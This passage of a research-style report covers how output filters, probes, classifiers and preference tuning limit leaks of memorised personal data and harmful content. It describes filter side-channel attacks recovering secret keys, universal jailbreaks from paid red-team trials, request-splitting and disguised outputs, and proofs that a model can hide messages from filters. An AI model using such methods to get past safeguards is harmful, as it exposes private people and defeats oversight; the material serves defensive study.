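This is a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in the training data. That fact alone can be private. If a psychiatric clinic trained a model on its letters to patients, anyone who learned that the training data included a letter to Ben Morgan would know he had been a patient there.

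Debenedetti and colleagues tried the method on Copilot, using code from successive versions of a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could write the code from every change made after October 2021, so its training data probably ended that month. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off. The results for older code contained some errors, which the researchers had expected because Copilot's filter seems to use approximate matching.

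They then showed that a filter can reveal text that the attacker does not know. The attacker starts from a known opening, works out which next token the filter blocks, adds that token, and repeats. The researchers built a filter from all the 20-token sequences in GPT-Neo's training data and added 1,000 secret keys, of the kind programmers use to log in to servers, that the models had never trained on. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on the model. The success rate was nearly the same for a model with 125 million weights and one with 2.7 billion, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

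This was a simulation, and the attacker had to know the text that came before each key. But a phone number would take far fewer queries than a key. If every check were reliable, an attacker who knew the exact words before a seven-digit number could find it in at most 70 checks, ten for each digit, instead of guessing among 10 million possible numbers.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not test a remedy for output filters, but they explain why differential privacy would not help. It protects only the model, while the filter's decision about a text depends entirely on whether that text is in the training data. Keeping the filter's design secret did not protect Copilot either. For filters that reject suspicious queries, the researchers suggest a random threshold but leave it to future work. Randomness would be awkward in a matching filter, because a filter that sometimes let a stored sequence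 through could no longer guarantee that such sequences are blocked.

A limit on queries would make the attack on long keys impractical, but it would protect phone numbers less. Indexing only public data, as Copilot now does, could also reduce the harm. When Copilot's filter blocks some code, it reveals that the code is in a public repository, which anyone can find out by searching GitHub. If a filter were built from clinic letters, its blocks would reveal information that the public can't look up.

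### Probes that detect recitation

Some researchers instead try to detect recitation from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They use probes, small classifiers that read these numbers and need no copy of the training data once in use. Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, found that probes for recited text needed fewer examples than text classifiers and worked better on new kinds of text. Their filter discards a flagged answer and samples another. *ISACL* (2025) applies a similar idea before the model writes anything.

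*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports the highest accuracy, using an open model with 1 billion weights. Slonski collected 100 passages that the model had memorised, such as famous speeches, Bible verses and licences, and paired each with a similar passage it had not memorised. A single neuron separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used one such neuron to label two million tokens from a large corpus and trained probes on the labels. The probes were 99.9% accurate, but this largely measures their agreement with the neuron that supplied the labels. They also scored close to 100% on a hand-picked set, although a speech reprinted on thousands of websites is a much easier case than a person's address.

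Rewording also defeated these probes. The probe's average score on memorised speeches was 98.6 out of 100, but it fell to 4.2 when Slonski replaced words with synonyms and placed five other reworded versions before the speech. The added versions explain part of the drop, since they cut the score to 47.2 even when the speech kept its original wording. The model still predicted the reworded speeches better than speeches it had not memorised, so it retained some memory that the probe did not detect.

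Slonski also examined 1,000 passages that the neuron and the probe had flagged as memorised although the model predicted them poorly. In 79% of them, the model predicted most of the text correctly but missed a few tokens, often because the passage came from a template that websites reuse with different names. The probe then shows that the model is reciting the template, but the name may be invented. Another 18% were stock phrases such as "Click here to", which the model had not memorised in the usual sense.

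*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) looks for the individual tokens that depend on memory. It compares the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text, using ω = log p − log p_ref, where p and p_ref are the two models' probabilities for the next token. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give the word "is" a high probability, so its ω is close to 0. If the first model gives the next part of the number a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, ω is about 6.8, so the measure picks out the private part of the sentence.

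The researchers use ω to set up a probe, after which they no longer need the reference model. Whenever the probe's reading passes a threshold while the model is generating text, the program adjusts the model's internal activity to make the memorised continuation less likely. On one model with 6.9 billion weights, this cut the share of test passages that the model reproduced from 89% to 7%. It also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, by half.

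Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on personal records, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of records that the model reproduced in full and a score for the model's general usefulness. The cautious setting intervenes only after the probe's score has passed the threshold at two tokens in a row.

| Copies of each record | Setting | Records reproduced | Usefulness |
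|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No intervention | 77% | 0.61 |
| 3 | Standard | 1% | 0.22 |
| 3 | Cautious | 35% | 0.47 |
| 8 | No intervention | 100% | 0.60 |
| 8 | Standard | 84% | 0.47 |
| 8 | Cautious | 100% | 0.57 |

With three copies, the method nearly stopped the leaks but cut the model's usefulness score by almost two-thirds. With eight copies, it failed on most records, so it gave the least protection to the records the model had memorised best.

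Probes should leak less information through side channels than matching filters do. A block might still reveal that the model had memorised a text, but it could not expose a key the model had never learned.

### Short, rare and reworded data

Matching works best on long passages, and most personal details are short. There are only 10 million seven-digit numbers, so a large corpus probably contains many of them, whether as phone numbers or as part numbers. A filter that stored strings this short would also block numbers that aren't phone numbers.

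Developers therefore match longer sequences, which include the words around the detail. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a Bloom filter for copyrighted text that stores sequences of 25 characters and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. The filter finds every quotation of at least 25 characters. In "My phone number is 555-6789", the last 25 characters are the number and the 17 characters before it. If the model writes "You can reach Ben on 555-6789" instead, the filter finds no match and the whole number gets through.

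Storing only repeated sequences, as MemFree did, partly fits the way models memorise. But the filter can catch an address only if the whole 10-token sequence around it repeats, as it would if the address appeared 50 times in the same email signature. If 50 people mention the address in 50 different sentences, there may be no sequence that occurs 10 times, and a model can still learn the address, as happened with the reworded biographies in *Hubble*.

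A developer could store every sequence, which would have made the Pile filter 25 times larger. This would block exact copies of rare text but also expose all of that text to the side channel. A model would probably never have produced a phone number that occurs once in its training data, so for that number the filter could create a bigger risk than the one it removes.

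## Attack trials of filters for harmful content

Developers also use output filters against dangerous or abusive content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. These filters have faced harder tests than personal-data detectors, and developers have even paid outsiders to get past them. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in 2025. Anthropic followed it in 2026 with a version that needs less computing power.

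### How a classifier stops a reply midway

A chatbot usually displays its reply while it is still writing, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the reply as it appears. It uses two classifiers, both language models with extra training. The first reads the user's request. The second reads the reply and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

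With a threshold of 0.8, a reply might continue through a general introduction (an estimate of 0.05) and a list of equipment (0.4), then end during the first step of a recipe (0.9). The user keeps everything that has already appeared, so a stop can come too late. When the researchers ran 10,000 attacks, 117 of the replies that the second classifier stopped had already revealed harmful information.

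The training examples come from a list of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. The developers discard any refusals, then translate and reword the remaining examples. They also rewrite some in the style of known attacks and add ordinary harmless requests.

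Including the permitted categories improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned more precisely where the forbidden topics begin. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real conversations.

### Two trials of the first version

In most of the trials, testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. The table compares the main trials of Anthropic's classifiers.

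| | First paid trial | Public trial, February 2025 | Paid trial of the 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question | Not stated |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (range 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Highest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first paid trial, an answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports that attackers submitted answered all ten questions, but more than 30 answered the easiest question and 4 answered the hardest. This early version of the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

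Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to see what each safeguard contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model without safeguards, 14% against a model with refusal training, 2% when the researchers added the request classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer gave what the original questions asked for.

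The better-known drop in successful attacks, from 86% to 4.4%, comes from an automated test of a later version. The researchers generated 10,000 attacks about chemical weapons and ran them with and without the classifiers. This version needed 23.7% more computing. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. It affected legitimate questions close to the forbidden subject more, blocking an extra 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry questions and 26% of the chemistry questions in a very difficult science exam.

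Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

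The attackers in this trial had two advantages over real ones. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the week. The four winners were 1.2% of the participants who passed at least one question and 0.03% of the 13,960 people who tried the system. Neither figure measures a determined attacker's chance of success, because most visitors probably gave up quickly.

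### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. The classifier for replies was not given the request, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

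An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first generation, so it understates how often attackers broke that design.

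The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, the final system first uses a probe, like those that detect recited text. At each token, the probe calculates a score z = w·a + b, where a is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, and w and b are values the probe learned in training. A positive z means that harm is more likely than not. If the score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a small language model also checks the exchange. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the language model's.

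Training such a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful reply may open with a harmless paragraph, and a probe that learned equally from every token would learn to flag such openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is its average score. A position with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4 (e⁷ ≈ 1,097). The probe is then penalized very little for treating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless text.

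In the paid trial, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours to find. This is the lowest rate of any version, but it rests on a single case. At the older design's rate, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards since testing the older design, so the trials are not strictly comparable.

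The reductions in computation and refusals are much better established. The final system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month. That is about a third less than the 0.073% the older design refused in the paper's own comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, measured from an earlier rate of 0.38%. These refusal rates include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

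The results for an intermediate version depended heavily on who attacked it. Paid attackers made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the reward programme found several with automated tools and considerable effort.

### Tests by other organisations

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading developers and reports its findings to the developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Jailbreaking one model took 10 minutes with a known attack, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took experts more than seven hours and required a new method.

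In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

OpenAI also runs paid trials. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. In July, its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and extended the programme to GPT-5.6, but reported no results.

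FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what an attacker would have to spend, because hours of expert time are hard to compare between teams. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand automated prompts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Developing an attack that worked in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. The benchmark tests all of a developer's safeguards at once, so it does not show how much of this difference is due to filters.

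### Image filters

The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, compares each finished picture with a stored set of forbidden concepts. A model called an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, u, and gives similar pictures similar lists. The filter stores a list of the same kind, v, for each concept and calculates the similarity cos θ = (u·v)/(|u||v|). It blocks the picture if the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

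A concept filter catches only images that resemble a stored concept. It might recognise nudity, but it cannot determine from the picture alone whether the person is real or has consented, which matters most for abusive images of real people. There is little recent evidence on how often these filters fail. In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues evaluated models released in 2026, including image generators, and found that current safeguards remain vulnerable to attack. They assessed the models' overall safety, so they give no failure rate for concept filters.

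### What carries over to personal data

An exchange classifier could also help with bare phone numbers, because it would see the user's question as well as the digits. But writing rules it could apply would be harder than it was for Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic could list the chemicals and activities to block, and few people have a harmless reason to ask about them. A conversation may not show which phone numbers are private, as in the case of the retired florist. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a filter can be strict without blocking much that people need.

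Davies (2025), a member of AISI's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the same model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the gap to the effort that companies put into the biological safeguards, so the comparison cannot show how much easier biological misuse itself is to defend against. The comparison also did not include personal data.

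A stalker may need only one correct answer, such as an address, while someone building a weapon needs many. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the weapon case with a simple calculation for a project in which every step must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with an unguarded model. With a guarded model, they assume that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which gives a 77% chance per step. The guard therefore reduces the chance of success from 7.7% to about 0.0002% over 50 steps, but only from 95% to 77% over a single step. A filter that performs very well in a search for universal jailbreaks could still do little to prevent the disclosure of one person's address.

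How quickly the classifier stops a reply also matters more for short items. In the first paid trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which is a small part of a long technical procedure but enough for several phone numbers. Even without this error, the classifier would have to stop the reply before the last few digits to protect a phone number.

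Attacks can also make the model's answers worse, which gives some protection against weapon builders. Two attacks that disguised the output cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This loss of accuracy may protect personal data less, because repeating a memorised phone number takes no scientific reasoning, but neither of Anthropic's papers tested this.

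Paid trials measure how much time, skill and money it takes to get past a filter, but not how often the filter fails in ordinary use, because attackers choose their own requests and keep changing them until something works. Personal data can also leak when nobody is attacking, for instance when a user asks for a plumber and the model gives the home number of someone with a similar name. To estimate how often that happens, a developer would need people to check the answers that the filter let through in a random sample of ordinary conversations.

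## Proofs about what output filters cannot guarantee

Tests can show how often a filter fails, but not that it will never fail. Some researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can guarantee that forbidden content never gets through. Most of these proofs concern harmful content in general and apply only in part to personal data.

### Rules about meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about form from rules about meaning. A rule about form concerns the characters in an output, for example "block any text that contains 555-0142". A rule about meaning concerns what the output conveys or does, for example "block any text that reveals where Ben Morgan lives".

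The first proof shows that some rules about meaning are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can apply them correctly in every case. It assumes that the model can write any computer program and that the filter must judge a program by what it does when it runs. The conclusion then follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that covers every rule of this kind except those that permit or forbid all programs.

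Suppose a program runs a long calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, looks up Ben's address and prints it. An output filter should block the program if the calculation finishes and pass it if the calculation runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can distinguish these two cases for every calculation, so no filter can judge every such program correctly.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and nothing else exists if and only if the rule defining what is forbidden is decidable. A rule is decidable if an algorithm can correctly determine, for every text, whether the rule forbids it. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted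 ones.

Real models have a length limit, so the forbidden texts they can produce form a finite list. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to write it. Undecidability also matters mainly for code, where a filter may have to predict what a program will do. A filter does not have to make such a prediction to block a sentence that states Ben's address.

### Reversible rewriting

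Glukhov and colleagues next consider ordinary text of limited length. They assume the model can apply any reversible rewriting, such as a cipher, to its answer when a user asks. The filter reads only the output and has no information about which rewriting the user can reverse. A rewritten text counts as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the user can recover it.

Suppose the filter permits "The weather is fine" and forbids "Ben lives in Leeds". Some reversible rewriting swaps these two sentences. If the model applied it to its output, a user who knew the rewriting would read the weather report as Ben's location. The filter cannot rule this out, so to guarantee that no forbidden meaning gets through, it must block the weather report too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must block everything.

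The swap in this example would be useless to an attacker, who would already need to know the sentence about Leeds to set it up. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a general method, such as encryption. Encrypted text often looks like gibberish, and a filter could block gibberish, though it would also block some legitimate code. The proof also does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

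### Harmless answers that add up

A user can also ask for harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and combine them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It gets past rules about form as well as rules about meaning, because the filter checks each answer separately.

Even a filter that permits only the outputs "yes" and "no" can leak a phone number. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, 24 such answers are enough to single out one of the 10 million seven-digit numbers. A filter that checks only outputs can rule this out only if it allows the same single output for every question.

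Personal data is especially easy to combine. Suppose Maria Costa, who lives in a town of 20,000 people, has written anonymously on a forum about her depression. Over three separate conversations, a chatbot with access to the forum tells a user that the author teaches at a school, was born in Portugal and plays the cello.

| What the user knows about the author | People who fit | Share of the town | Leakage (bits) |
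|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 20,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Also teaches at a school | 200 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Also was born in Portugal | 4 | 0.02% | 3.07 |
| Also plays the cello | 1 | 0.005% | 14.29 |

Each fact fits many people and is absent from the usual lists of PII, but together the facts fit only Maria. A user who can find out which teachers in the town match all of them therefore learns about her depression.

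The last column uses a measure from later work by the same group. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define the leakage of forbidden information as

L = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The ratio p₁/p₀ alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 like a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying by p₁ makes the second rise count 100 times as much.

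In the example, the user considers everyone who fits the facts to be equally likely. After the first fact, L is 1/200 × log₂ 100, or about 0.03 bits. The fact about the cello adds more than 11 bits, although it is no more private than the others. How much an answer reveals therefore depends on what the user already knows, which the filter usually cannot determine.

The researchers tested this kind of attack with multiple-choice questions on biological and chemical hazards, selected because a filter flagged them as unsafe. A small model broke each question into about six harmless-looking ones, put them to a larger model protected by the filter, and combined the answers. On the biology questions, the average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions,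 one of the two small models showed no clear advantage over the jailbreak. The experiment did not include personal data. Combining answers may be easier with personal data, since noticing that only one person fits takes no technical knowledge.

A developer could limit leakage instead of judging whether each answer is acceptable. If every answer leaks at most ε bits on average, k answers leak at most kε bits, plus an extra term if the answers depend on one another. The paper describes enforcing such a limit by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing question would leak 3 bits and the limit is 0.3, the model can answer only 10% of the time, so harmless users also lose 90% of their answers. The developer would also have to know the most an answer could leak to any possible attacker, including one who already has two of the facts about Maria.

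### Content hidden by cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach their results differently, by assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, a product of two primes. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder, and squares that in turn, for t squarings in total. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The maker replaces the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with 12, its remainder when divided by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. With a very large n, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications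 even if t is a trillion. A solver who cannot factor n has to do all trillion squarings in order.

The first result concerns filters that check prompts. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it has no access to the model's weights, and that ordinary prompts vary widely. A program that writes prompts chooses its words partly with random numbers. An attacker can replace those numbers with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution decrypts it. Both look random, so the prompt looks ordinary. The researchers construct a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

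The result about output filters assumes a filter that receives a prompt and the model's answer, and accepts or rejects them. The filter may run for longer than the model, but not long enough to solve the puzzle. A measure H gives every output a harm score, with 0 for harmless outputs. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H during use, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs. Computing H may take far longer than either can run.

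In this setting, take any measure H and any efficient model M whose outputs vary enough. There is then a second model M′, about as fast as M, and a second measure H′, with three properties:

- H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful.
- H′ agrees with H on almost all of M's ordinary outputs.
- No filter within the time limit can distinguish the outputs of M′ from those of M.

In the proof, M′ hides a puzzle and a harmful message in the wording of an ordinary-looking text. H′ solves the puzzle and scores the message, much as a recipient willing to spend the time would. The model and the recipient need no shared secret. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, presents this as an advance on the encryption argument of Glukhov and colleagues.

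Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A filter can recognise a home address in plain text without a long computation, so the theorem does not apply to it. More computing time would not help with the retired florist's number either, because the filter lacks the facts it needs. The theorem would matter for personal data only if a model hid the data in other text. Ordinary leaks of memorised text do not involve such hiding, and someone would probably have to build or train a model to do it.

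The 2025 paper acknowledges that its constructed model may seem contrived, but argues that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. It cites a flaw in Ethereum blockchain programs that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously when a model's developer is not trustworthy.

The papers' conclusions go further than their theorems. The researchers conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and the 2026 version adds that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. They prove that no outside filter works for every possible model, which leaves open how well filters work on the models companies sell. Equal spending would not remove the limit on output filters, because that result holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model.

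### Average failure rates and fixed lists

All of these proofs concern worst cases, and none implies a minimum average failure rate. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any model, some finite set of texts accounts for 99.9% of what it is likely to write. If people checked every text in that set, a filter could pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through and would wrongly block fewer than one answer in 1,000. The set would be far too large for anyone to check, but their example shows that a filter can have a very low error rate even when the rule it enforces is undecidable.

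Attackers can still do serious harm when the average disclosure rate is low. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, a million uses lead to about 50 disclosures, however well the filter works for everyone else. In a 2024 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues suggest that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably. They consider rewriting and combined answers more practical threats.

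Rules about a text's form avoid undecidability, because a program can check the text against a fixed list of strings and find every exact match. But rewordings still get through, as they do with MemFree.

A stricter rule permits only texts on an approved list. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates for this, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]", with another program filling in the blanks. A developer can check every template in advance, and an encrypted message is very unlikely to match one by chance. But the model can then write only what its developer foresaw. And most of the personal data is in the blanks, so the developer still has to decide who may see it.

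### What differential privacy guarantees instead

Other methods avoid judging the text altogether. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) cites impossibility results like these as a reason to work with the probabilities that models give to their outputs. Differential privacy acts earlier, during training. A training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

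Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Here ε is a privacy setting rather than a number of bits. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

Suppose a model trained without Ben's record has a one-in-a-million chance of giving out his phone number over some series of questions. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding his record to the training data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 in a million, or 0.3%.

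The limit covers everything anyone does with the finished model, so unlike the limit on leakage per answer, it does not grow with the number of questions. If the three facts about Maria came from a single training record, one limit would cover all three answers together.

However, differential privacy limits what a model learns from a record and does not restrict what the model can output. If Ben's number appears in 50 records, the factor becomes e^(50ε), which is about 5 × 10²¹ when ε = 1 and gives no protection. The guarantee also does not cover data that reaches the model after training, such as a medical letter that a user pastes in.

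## Training experiments with preference tuning

Unlike a filter, preference tuning is meant to stop the model from writing text that discloses personal data. Chatbot developers already use preference tuning to make answers more helpful, so they can add examples about privacy with little extra work. Researchers have tested how much such training reduces leaks and whether models memorise the preference data, which often comes from users.

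### How RLHF works

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. The result is called the reference model. It writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people rank them.

The developers then train a reward model to score each answer so that the scores predict the rankings. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a refusal to give out a home address scores 2 and an answer with the address scores 0. The reward model then predicts that people would choose the refusal 88% of the time.

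In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. The second term penalises moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that the penalty keeps the model from drifting so far that its behaviour breaks down.

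RLHF can teach a model only the distinctions that raters notice. A rater could not tell that the florist with the old shop number had retired, so RLHF could not teach the model to distinguish that florist from one still in business.

### One privacy pair under DPO

DPO needs no reward model. Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and training minimises

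−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

Each term inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

Suppose the prompt is "Where does Ben Morgan live?", the preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer gives his address. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to 1 and lowers the rejected answer's to −3, then with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.1 × (1 − (−3))) = −log 0.599, or about 0.513.

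The answer that leaks the address is now about 20 times (e³) less likely. If the model gave it 20% of the time before training, it now gives it 1%, so someone who asks often enough will probably still get the address.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.513 if the refusal's log-ratio had fallen by 1 and the leaking answer's by 5, even though the refusal would be less likely than before. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and some of those could give the same address in other words.

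### Why older memories survive

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. The model that maximises it gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities, except where the rewards of different answers differ. If a leak scores 0.3 less than a refusal, its odds against the refusal fall by a factor of e^(0.3/β). That is about 20 with β = 0.1, but only 1.8 with β = 0.5. If the two answers score the same, the odds stay the same. Real training only approximates this solution, and it puts no direct pressure on a memory that none of its prompts bring up.

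Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google measured this effect in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They had a language model write 6,554 Python programs and planted 100 invented file paths containing people's names in 1,489 of them. Each path appeared about 15 times. The team fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion weights, on these programs and then applied RLHF using other data.

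After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the planted paths in 54.8% of its completions. With a strong penalty (0.5), the rate after RLHF was still 54.8%. It fell to 46.8% with a penalty of 0.1 and to 12.6% with a penalty of 0.005. The reward model had never seen the planted programs, so it had not been trained to give the paths low scores. These results show how ordinary RLHF affects data the model has already memorized. RLHF aimed at privacy could reduce the rate further.

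The fine-tuned model had also memorised 319 longer pieces of code, and between 43% and 47% of them stayed memorised after RLHF at all three penalty strengths. According to the paper's abstract, memorised examples survive "in the majority of cases", which is true of the file paths under the two stronger penalties but not of these longer pieces. A completion counted as memorised if it differed from the original by at most 10%, so one that differed by slightly more counted as forgotten.

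Developers cannot simply remove the penalty. In a related run with the penalty set to 0.005, the model eventually answered every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python.

### Memorisation of the preference data

Companies often collect preference data from their users' conversations, so it can contain personal details too. When Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model directly on planted programs, it memorised 17.6% of the longer pieces of code and reproduced the planted paths in 50% of completions. When they used the same programs to train the reward model instead, the language model memorised 0.9% of the longer pieces and reproduced none of the paths.

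The likely reason is that a reward carries little information. During RLHF, the language model received the prompts from this data but not the original answers, and it got only one score for each answer it wrote. Even after 70 passes through the prompts, the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them.

Methods that train directly on pairs of answers expose the model to the text of both. The team tested one of these, identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion weights memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the longer pieces, but reproduced only 0.6% of the planted file paths, the experiment's closest equivalent to personal data. The Gemma models differ from the model in the RLHF test, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. There is strong evidence that RLHF is the safer choice for long passages, but the evidence is weak for short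 personal details.

A rater's choice can be private even if the text being rated is not. For example, Jiang and colleagues point out that ratings on political questions could expose the rater's views. Their version of DPO adds randomness to the loss, so that reversing a rater's choice changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. They used it to train models with up to 32 billion weights. The guarantee covers only the choice, so it would not protect a phone number that a user had typed into the prompt.

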